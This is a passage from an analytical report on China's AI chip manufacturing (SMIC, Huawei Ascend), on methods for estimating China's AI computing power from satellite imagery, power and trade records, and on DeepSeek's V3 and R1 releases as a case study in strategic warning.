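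A single number from such a table can be very misleading. The lowest wires in the Kirin 9030 are spaced at 32.5 nanometres, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's newest laptop chips, yet Intel's process can fit far more transistors in the same area. Intel has moved the power wiring to the back of the chip, so the wires on the front don't need to be as close together.

SMIC needs closely spaced wires, which are expensive for it to make. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and American pressure has kept them out of China. SMIC therefore uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and extra manufacturing steps to split each printed line into two or four finer ones. Each added step costs money and increases the risk of misaligned layers.

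### Foreign parts in Huawei's AI chips

Phone teardowns made SMIC look more capable than Washington had assumed, but teardowns of Huawei's Ascend AI chips made it look less capable. In October 2024, TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in an Ascend 910B, four years after TSMC was supposed to have stopped supplying Huawei. TSMC had been selling the dies to Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, and halted those shipments. Epoch AI estimates that purchases through Sophgo totaled roughly $500 million in 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, another SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way.

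Huawei's next AI chip, the 910C, joins two such dies in one package. A teardown found that it too contains TSMC silicon, along with high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies said they had stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Much of this memory probably reached China legally through other buyers. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips.

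Anyone who counted Ascend chips without opening them would have credited SMIC with dies that TSMC made. The distinction mattered for forecasting because a stockpile of TSMC dies would eventually run out, while SMIC could keep producing its own. But a teardown of one 910C shows only where that chip's parts came from. Estimating the share of all 910Cs with foreign dies would take a large sample, and these chips are much harder to buy than phones. TechInsights may find them even harder to buy because China put the company on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, as Particle News reported.

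### SMIC's progress since 2023

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC made the Kirin 9030 with N+3, an extension of the 7-nanometre family that is still well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC made each logic cell shorter and narrower, which cut its area by about 18% (see the table above). For months before TechInsights examined the chip, industry observers had guessed that the process was 5-nanometre, 6-nanometre or an improved N+2.

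SMIC's N+3 process is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, but density is only part of what makes a chip good. Ahmad and Wagner report that the low-power core in an Apple phone chip does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's designs and part from SMIC's process. Ahmad and Wagner think a later process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation without EUV, though each change required makes the next one harder.

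Huawei's other route is to stack one die on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It first used the technique in the Kirin 9050 Pro, the processor in its Mate 90 phones, in October 2026. Huawei says the technique raises density by 54%, a figure that counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. It plans to split the same logic circuit between layers so that signals travel shorter distances. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) reports that a teardown showed the lower die of the first chip is mostly cache and input-output circuits. That is closer to what AMD already does when it stacks extra cache on its processors. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) makes the same comparison and calls the results impressive. Huawei can therefore bond two working dies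 in a commercial product, but it has yet to show that it can split most of a processor between layers. *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, Huawei's consumer chief, said just before the launch that the company still faced constraints.

Stacking is further off for AI chips, and Huawei does not plan to use it in an Ascend until 2030. An Ascend is several times larger than a phone processor and draws hundreds of watts rather than perhaps 10, which makes stacking much harder.

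### Reports of a Chinese EUV machine

SMIC would not need most of these workarounds if it had its own EUV machine. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the project, that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Chan (2026) repeated the report to a House committee in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* and added that practical use was probably years away.

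Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) provides some supporting evidence. It notes that the Harbin Institute of Technology and a Shanghai equipment maker have filed patents on two different ways of generating EUV light. The patents show that people are working on the problem, but it is hard to tell from them whether a whole machine works, since it also needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run reliably for months. Overall, there is decent evidence that the programme is serious, but little that it will deliver soon. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to matter before 2030. Chan also mentions SMIC's trial of a Chinese-built deep-ultraviolet machine. This machine is more modest but could matter sooner, because it would reduce SMIC's dependence on imported tools for the methods it already uses.

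A teardown might not identify the first Chinese chip made with EUV. TSMC uses EUV for some layers of N6, but Ahmad and Wagner could not tell from their slices which layers those were. They could infer from the spacing whether each printed line had produced two lines or four, but not what kind of light had printed it. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the patterning method for every layer, so a study like that would be more likely to detect EUV.

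### From wafers to chips

A phone teardown cannot show SMIC's yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, because SMIC discards the dies that fail and the laboratory sees only one that works. Output and cost both depend on yield.

The arithmetic is simple:

*chips per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip*

The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and about 80 whole dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. If SMIC gave the chip 5,000 wafers a month, it would make 4.8 million dies a year. At a yield of 20%, 960,000 of them would work, enough for 480,000 chips. At 50%, the same wafers would produce 2.4 million working dies, enough for 1.2 million chips, or 2.5 times as many. Some chips also fail during packaging, and if 80% survived, the totals would fall to 384,000 and 960,000.

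Yields of 20% to 50% are realistic. Recorded Future cites reports that Ascend yields rose from 20% to 40% in about a year. Higher yields lower the cost of each good die, which carries the cost of making five dies at a 20% yield but only two at 50%. Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro* estimates the cost of making the Kirin 9000s, but any such estimate has to assume a yield.

Die size is a clue to a factory's yield, the share of dies that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield is *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the die area and *D* is the number of defects per unit area. If a 665 mm² die yields 20%, a 400 mm² die from the same factory should yield about 38%. A wafer also fits more of the smaller dies, about 143, so the number of good dies per wafer rises from 16 to about 54, and the total area of working silicon roughly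 doubles. Huawei reduced the die size to about 400 mm² in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason was poor yield, now that SMIC has to make dies that TSMC used to supply.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

American officials and private analysts gave very different estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that the most it could make was 200,000. Patel and colleagues called that number "significantly off the mark" and estimated four times as many. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* summarises figures from Bloomberg's sources, which cover only the 910C.

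| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | at most 200,000 | – | Huawei's capacity to make Ascends |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | For 2026, only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 | about 600,000 | 910C only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | All Ascends |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Kessler spoke of production capacity and did not publish his calculations. If he meant chips that China could make from start to finish, he would have left out those with TSMC dies, which the SemiAnalysis figure includes. Press reports also switch between dies and chips, although a 910C needs two dies. Bloomberg's sources said Huawei might make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, which would be enough for 800,000 910Cs.

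The rest depends on how SMIC uses its factories. Patel and colleagues estimate its capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Even at a yield of 20%, Kessler's 200,000 chips would have needed only about 2,100 wafers a month, less than 5% of that capacity. His figure could still be right if SMIC reserved nearly all its wafers for phone processors, which are smaller, easier to make and more profitable. Other AI chip designers also want a share of SMIC's capacity. Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese rivals, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026.

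Estimates of SMIC's capacity are uncertain. Chan testified, citing Nikkei, that Chinese factories made 20,000 advanced wafers a year and aimed to reach 100,000. He probably meant per month, because 20,000 wafers would hold only about 9 million phone processors even if every processor worked, and Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Production time is another source of error. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. Factory space that opened in the autumn of 2025 therefore contributed nothing to that year's total.

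Epoch AI takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the close match between their estimates for 2025 is weaker support than a match between independent estimates would be. Both sides also had a stake in the answer, because Kessler ran the controls whose success was in question and SemiAnalysis was arguing for tighter controls on memory. But only the private estimates account for where the dies and memory came from, so the true number for 2025 was more likely in the high hundreds of thousands than below 200,000.

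The two private forecasts for 2026 give similar figures for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis expected enough of this memory for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI expected 240,000 chips. Epoch AI's total is much higher because it also includes 430,000 older chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 80,000 new ones with smuggled memory, and 750,000 of a version called the 950PR, which appears to use slower, more plentiful memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading language models, but Huawei built the 950PR to process the user's input, the stage of running a model where slow memory matters least. SemiAnalysis's mistake was similar to one CIA analysts made about Soviet uranium in 1947.

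Epoch AI's total matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal, but a company's target is not evidence that it will meet it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not make enough Ascends to meet demand. On paper, even 1.5 million Ascends would equal only about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the same year. An error as large as the gap between Kessler and SemiAnalysis would move that share to about 1% or 15%, which would matter much more for judging export controls than for ranking the two companies. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, so Ascend output alone does not show how much computing power China has.

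## Estimating China's AI computing power from satellite images, power and trade records

China's AI computing power comes from Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese firms bought legally or smuggled, chips from about a dozen smaller Chinese designers, and machines that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts estimate the total in two ways. They can find data centres and estimate how many chips each one holds from its cooling and power equipment, or they can add up the chips that manufacturers have sold and try to trace where they went. The best recent estimates put about 10% of the world's AI compute inside China, or about 14% including what Chinese firms rent abroad.

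### Finding a data centre

The search for a data centre usually begins with text. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how analysts read company announcements, news reports and social media posts, which may name only a city or county, and then study satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land there and compared the new buildings on it with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

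A warehouse can have the same footprint as a data centre, so analysts also look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are boxes with fans on top, usually around the building or on its roof. The generators stand in a row beside the building. The substation connects the site to the grid, and in the United States it normally looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment. Chinese operators often put the substation inside a plain rectangular building, which analysts can recognise only by the cables coming out of it.

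Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show a fan, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and a roof went up. To count fans, Epoch AI buys images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, but it has far fewer of these. It had seven of Huawei's site at Horinger by late August 2026, so a building there could have been running for weeks before anyone noticed.

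In the United States, analysts can also estimate a data centre's power capacity from air-quality permits. Operators need these permits for diesel generators, and the applications give the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough generators to run the whole site, although at the largest AI data centres the backup increasingly falls short of that. Analysts have fewer such documents for Chinese sites. When the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart AI clusters planned through 2030, it left out China because there was too little information about Chinese projects.

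Plans are also weaker evidence than buildings, because companies change them. Microsoft paused the second phase of a data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek is planning a site of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, which might partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The report cites unnamed people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But a gigawatt site is very hard to miss once builders start clearing the land, so satellite images should show whether it is being built long before it opens.

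### From fans to megawatts

A building can run only as many chips as its cooling system can handle. Epoch AI's analysts fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space the unit takes up. They then calculate:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

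*total site power = IT power × peak overhead*

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, and the peak overhead accounts for the site's other electricity use, mainly cooling. Epoch AI normally sets the peak overhead at 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and at 1.4 for other operators.

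This method can be accurate, as it was for a Google building in Omaha. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. SemiAnalysis used the same approach at Colossus 2, the data centre that Elon Musk's xAI was building in Memphis. It counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025 and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

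According to the manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. But its analysts had tuned the model partly on those reference figures, so a new site would be a harder test. They claim, more cautiously, that 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

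Misreading the equipment can cause much larger errors. At the Wisconsin site, Epoch AI's analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes this step difficult for others to check.

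The best protection against error is several kinds of evidence. For a data centre that Oracle and OpenAI are developing in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on the power of each building, including reported figures and its own models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Analysts rarely have that many sources for a Chinese site.

### A worked example

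Consider an imaginary site that draws 100 megawatts and is full of H100s. The figures are illustrative.

1. Dividing 100 megawatts by an overhead of 1.2 leaves about 83 megawatts for computing equipment.
2. An installed H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so 83 megawatts can run about 60,000 of them.
3. Each H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that rate for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, 60,000 chips perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

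That would be a large training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts training for the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations. But each assumption could be wrong, and the table varies only one of them at a time.

| Assumption in the example | Lower case | Operations (× 10²⁶) | Higher case | Operations (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
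| Site draws 100 MW | 71 MW | 1.5 | 140 MW | 2.8 |
| Overhead of 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| H100 chips | Ascends, as at Horinger | 1.4 | GB200s, as at Colossus 2 | 3.9 |
| 40% of peak speed | 30% | 1.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 100 days | 50 days | 1.0 | 200 days | 4.1 |
| 16-bit operations | – | – | 8-bit operations | 4.1 |

If every assumption erred in the same direction, the answer could be anywhere from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁷, a hundredfold range. Independent errors partly cancel, so an uncertainty of about a factor of three in either direction is more realistic. The first three rows determine the site's computing power, which is uncertain by roughly a factor of two. The other rows depend on what the operator does with the chips, which an outsider usually has to guess.

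The type of chip matters most when comparing China with the United States. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, needs about 170 megawatts of IT power for its 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each. An analyst who assumed that the site was full of H100s would estimate about 121,000, which is 50% too many. The GB200s at Colossus 2 need well under 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so a megawatt there provides nearly three times as much computing power as a megawatt at Horinger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, a much larger gap than a comparison of megawatts would suggest.

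Satellite images do not show which chips are inside a building. For American sites, Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. This inference is fairly safe for Google, which mostly uses its own chips. At Horinger, Huawei owns the site and makes the chips, and its documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models. But another Chinese operator might have Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia chips bought legally before Washington banned them, smuggled Nvidia chips, or a mixture, and all of these need similar cooling.

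### The planned data centres in Xinjiang

Documents can fill this gap because buyers often have to name the chips they want. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in the country's western deserts. Its reporters had analysed investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to the financial site TipRanks.

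An approval shows that a local government has accepted a project and roughly when, a tender can give the model and number of the servers, and a filing can identify the company behind the project. One company, Nyocor, planned to install 625 servers with eight H100s each, or 5,000 chips, starting with 250 servers, according to the technology site 3DTested. Across all the projects, most of the chips, about 80,500, were to go to a single compound in Yiwu County, in Xinjiang. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg also confirmed the location of a construction site there, on the edge of the Gobi Desert. Accounts of the investigation variously put the number of data centres at 30, about three dozen and 39.

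Bloomberg could not confirm that the companies had the chips or would be able to get them. The Asia Business Daily headline is therefore wrong, since the documents showed plans to install chips, not that China had secured any. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted that China could obtain so many. Nvidia argued that an efficient data centre could not be built from smuggled products, but it has an obvious interest in saying so because its own chips may have been smuggled. Project developers may also exaggerate their plans, because local governments are more likely to approve ambitious data centres.

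Satellite images could test part of the plan. Under the worked example's assumptions, 80,500 H100s would need about 135 megawatts and some 70 to 80 chillers of the size used at Colossus 2. If the compound in Yiwu had only a dozen, most of the chips could not be running there. If it had 80, the plan would be more credible, although the chillers could be cooling Ascend chips instead. Nyocor's 5,000 chips would draw only about 8 megawatts, and satellite detection has not worked reliably for sites that small.

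### Counting chips instead of buildings

The other method starts with sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from China, so analysts can estimate how many chips it sold there by dividing that revenue by the price of the models on sale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data notes that China provided about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and that in the spring of 2025 Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the H20, a chip it weakened to comply with American export controls. For Chinese chips, analysts use company reports and share-listing prospectuses.

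ChinaTalk used such figures to add up China's compute from every source. It estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is the largest part, at about 1.03 million. Chinese chips, mostly Huawei's, account for about 904,000, and legal imports for about 460,000. The estimate for smuggled chips is smaller but much less certain.

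H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed. Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100-equivalents because Nvidia sharply cut their speed. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' questions. The H100-equivalent total is therefore a better measure of China's capacity to train models than of its capacity to serve customers.

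A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, independently estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates are so uncertain that it could be partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten. It had raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 by 30% after news of a single smuggling case.

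The Chinese government publishes figures too, but it is hard to tell what they measure. One of ChinaTalk's readers cited an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second, at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, the figure equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without foreign rentals. If they are 8-bit, it equals half as many. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports an earlier official target of 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025, at 32-bit precision, but this is even less useful for estimating AI compute because much of that capacity has little to do with AI.

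Customs records should show where chips go without relying on what buyers disclose. Their main weakness is broad product codes, which the data site World Trade Atlas warns cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs. The site also warns that a shipment's value reflects price as well as quantity. Analysts can partly get around these problems by comparing both countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but differences in how the two countries classify goods or record a shipment's origin could also explain some of it.

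Power data offer a rough check on the total. On the assumptions used above, 1.8 million H100-equivalents would draw 3 gigawatts if the chips were all as efficient as H100s, and about 4.5 gigawatts if they were all like the Ascends at Horinger. Either amount is too small a share of China's electricity use to stand out in national statistics. Wasil and colleagues suggest measuring the supply to individual data centres instead, using grid data that a foreign government would probably have to steal. They expect estimates of operations from energy use to be coarse, so the method might reveal only large sites.

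### China's share of the world's AI compute

The main estimates are fairly close once one allows for what each of them counts.

| Estimate | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips since 2022, by the country where they ended up | about 10% | 72% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad | about 14% | – |
| ChinaTalk, without rentals | Chips in China | about 9% | – |
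| Visuals for Humans | Known AI clusters up to 2025 | 10.8% | 77.6% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and combines customs records with data on domestic production. The ChinaTalk percentages are shares of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure for the leading chip designers. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China almost matches Epoch AI's, but the two are not fully independent because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. Most of the difference between 10% and 14% comes from whether rented machines are counted.

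The last row deserves the least weight. It comes from Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which uses a separate Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together) and includes only the 482 whose location and performance are known. Chinese operators disclose less than American ones, so more of their clusters are probably missing. The Federal Reserve, which used Epoch AI's data up to July 2025, therefore treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

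Adding up the computing power of known sites also gives a much lower total than counting chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data-centre database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. It calculated that share by comparing the sites with its own data on chip sales, so an error in the sales figures would also change the coverage estimate. Much of the rest is probably in the many sites below 100 megawatts. In China, it would take about 22 sites the size of Horinger, one of the country's largest, to hold 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Adding up the sites in the database would not give China's share either, because Epoch AI deliberately includes smaller sites outside the United States to balance its coverage.

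All these shares go out of date quickly. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace continued for a year while China added nothing, its share would fall from 10% to 3%. China is adding a good deal, but Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. China's share will therefore probably shrink unless it can import many more Nvidia chips.

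### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without bringing them into China. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in other countries, subject to checks on who the customers are and what they do with it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents abroad. Most of this computing power is in Southeast Asian data centres, especially a cluster that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses in the Malaysian state of Johor with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk worked partly from reports and tender documents, then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute served Chinese companies.

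*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available for anyone to rent. It excludes sales to China, to companies that offer no cloud services and to the leading American AI developers. The 9 million is an upper limit on what China rents, since most of the customers are not Chinese. ChinaTalk's estimate would be about 11% of the 9 million, which is plausible but hard to verify.

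Even the ownership of a foreign data centre can be unclear. The non-profit C4ADS (2026) examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, reportedly more than any other firm in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Chips that Megaspeed keeps in Southeast Asia count towards that region's share in customs-based estimates, whoever uses them.

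ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use much of this rented compute for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between China and the foreign sites. That delay would be a serious obstacle to a run that combined chips in both places, but it hardly matters if the whole run takes place abroad, because the engineers only need to deliver the data and collect the finished model. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) relays, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, intending to build models on Nvidia chips there and take them home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report. A ChinaTalk reader suggested that rules against exporting Chinese users' data may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

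It is also unclear who uses data centres inside China, where Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to serve a variety of customers. Even in the United States, where companies disclose far more, Epoch AI often doesn't know which AI developer is renting a given data centre or how much of it they rent.

A developer can also split a training run among sites much more than 10 kilometres apart, the distance within which Epoch AI normally treats buildings as one data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips and their supply chain over searching for buildings. Splitting a run among ten sites makes it harder to see from above but does not reduce the number of chips it needs, so a good count of chips would still put an upper limit on estimates of its size.

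## DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 as a test of warning

Even an accurate count of chips does not show how good a developer's models will be. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou with far fewer chips than its American rivals, released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had announced only the previous September. On 27 January, American share prices fell sharply. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) puts the drop in Nvidia's shares at 17%, or about $600 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company in American history.

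Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the releases had surprised them, according to The Cipher Brief. Yet DeepSeek had published much of what surprised them, some of it months earlier.

### From hedge fund to market shock

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI to trade. *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), reports that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before American export controls, and made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek itself because outside investors saw no business model, so foreign analysts had no funding announcements or share prospectuses to read, but they did have DeepSeek's papers.

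| Date | Event | What was public | Who had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | High-Flyer sets up DeepSeek | Its ambition to build human-level AI | Chinese journalists, that year |
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | An open model that beat Meta's Llama 2 in DeepSeek's tests | AI researchers |
| May 2024 | V2 | A design that cut training costs by 42.5% from the previous model | SemiAnalysis and American AI companies |
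| June 2024 | Coder-V2 | Coding results close to GPT-4 Turbo's | AI researchers |
| Autumn 2024 | No major paper | Earlier code, free to download | Some American military staff |
| December 2024 | V3 | Weights, training hours and the $5.6 million figure | China specialists, by early January |
| January 2025 | R1 | Weights and training method | Nearly everyone, by 27 January |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also gave about a month's notice of R1. It said that DeepSeek had improved V3 by training it on reasoning from "the DeepSeek R1 series models", which showed that the company already had a working reasoning model. The introduction reported the low training cost. One participant in a discussion published as ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* had read the paper and written about the company right after New Year. Investors reacted weeks later, so the market fall is a poor measure of what anyone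 could have known.

Other signs would have seemed less telling at the time than they do now. The Cipher Brief cites flattering profiles in the Chinese press in 2023, a new office of 1,950 square metres, and a Hangzhou scheme that reimburses AI developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing a year. Many start-ups get flattering profiles, and an office that size holds perhaps 200 people. Alibaba is also based in Hangzhou, so the scheme did not point to DeepSeek in particular. DeepSeek's models were much better evidence because anyone could download and test them.

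The Pentagon's early contact with DeepSeek is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds. The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that military staff began downloading DeepSeek code in autumn 2024. Security teams were not worried because they did not realise the code came from China. The Cipher Brief says that staff were already using the chatbot that autumn, and infers that some national security officials knew what DeepSeek could do. In Bloomberg's account, the chatbot became a problem only in January, when staff connected to Chinese servers for at least two days before the Pentagon began blocking the site on the 28th. There is no sign that anyone who tried the earlier code told an intelligence analyst about it.

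### What the $5.6 million paid for

The figure comes from a short calculation in the V3 paper:

*2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million*

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and the final stage, which shapes how it answers users, took only 5,000. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price.

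Outsiders could check whether the hours were plausible. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations for each parameter in use and each token, a token being a word or part of a word. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do about three times as many at 16-bit precision, or six times as many at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek used for much of the work. A competent team could reach that speed, so the claim is plausible without a hidden cluster. The published weights confirm the figure of 37 billion active parameters, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own account.

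*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, about 11 times as many as V3, and performed no better. Most of that gap exists because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3 uses. V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the model. DeepSeek had described its version of this design in the V2 paper seven months earlier.

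The $5.6 million leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent to be able to train V3. The paper itself excludes earlier research and trial runs in the sentence after the total. The figure also omits wages, the purchase of the chips, and the additional cost of R1. Patel and colleagues note that one of V2's main innovations, a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering, took a team several months to develop. For comparison, they put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars, although Anthropic had raised billions. DeepSeek's saving on training was therefore large, but far smaller than it looked to people who were alarmed by comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole budget.

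DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 did not state how much computing power the company used to train the model. Patel and colleagues thought at the time that DeepSeek had left the figure out because it would have shown that the company had more chips than people supposed. The version that *Nature* published that September put the figure at about 147,000 H800 hours on 512 chips, or roughly $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the hours used for V3, so it does not support their guess.

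### How many chips DeepSeek held

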